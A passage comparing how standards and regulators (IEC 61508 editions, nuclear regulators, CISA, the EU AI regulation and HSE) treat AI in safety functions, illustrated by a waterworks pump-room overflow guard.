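| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Standard | Not recommended above SIL 1 |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | Standard awaiting publication | Class I yes, class II with TS 22440, class III no |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Discussion paper | Possibly, if other systems can deal with its failures |
| CISA | Voluntary guidance | Language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions |

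A company could therefore legally sell a machine-learned overflow guard in the EU and still fail to persuade an assessor who applies the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. A waterworks that keeps AI out of its safety functions avoids most of this conflict, but its AI controller may still need a legal check.

The documents also differ on what people should do. CISA wants a human in the loop partly because AI may be unreliable, while ONR does not want a reactor's safety to depend on anybody acting within the first 30 minutes. The waterworks can follow both if an operator supervises the AI and the float switch acts without waiting for the operator.

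The ways of deciding what counts as a safety system are harder to reconcile. The EU regulation's preamble starts from the purpose the provider gives the AI, while HSE's inspectors look at what the system does, whatever its label. They could treat an energy-saving AI as a safety system if staff rely on it to keep the pump room dry, even though its supplier never intended it to be one.
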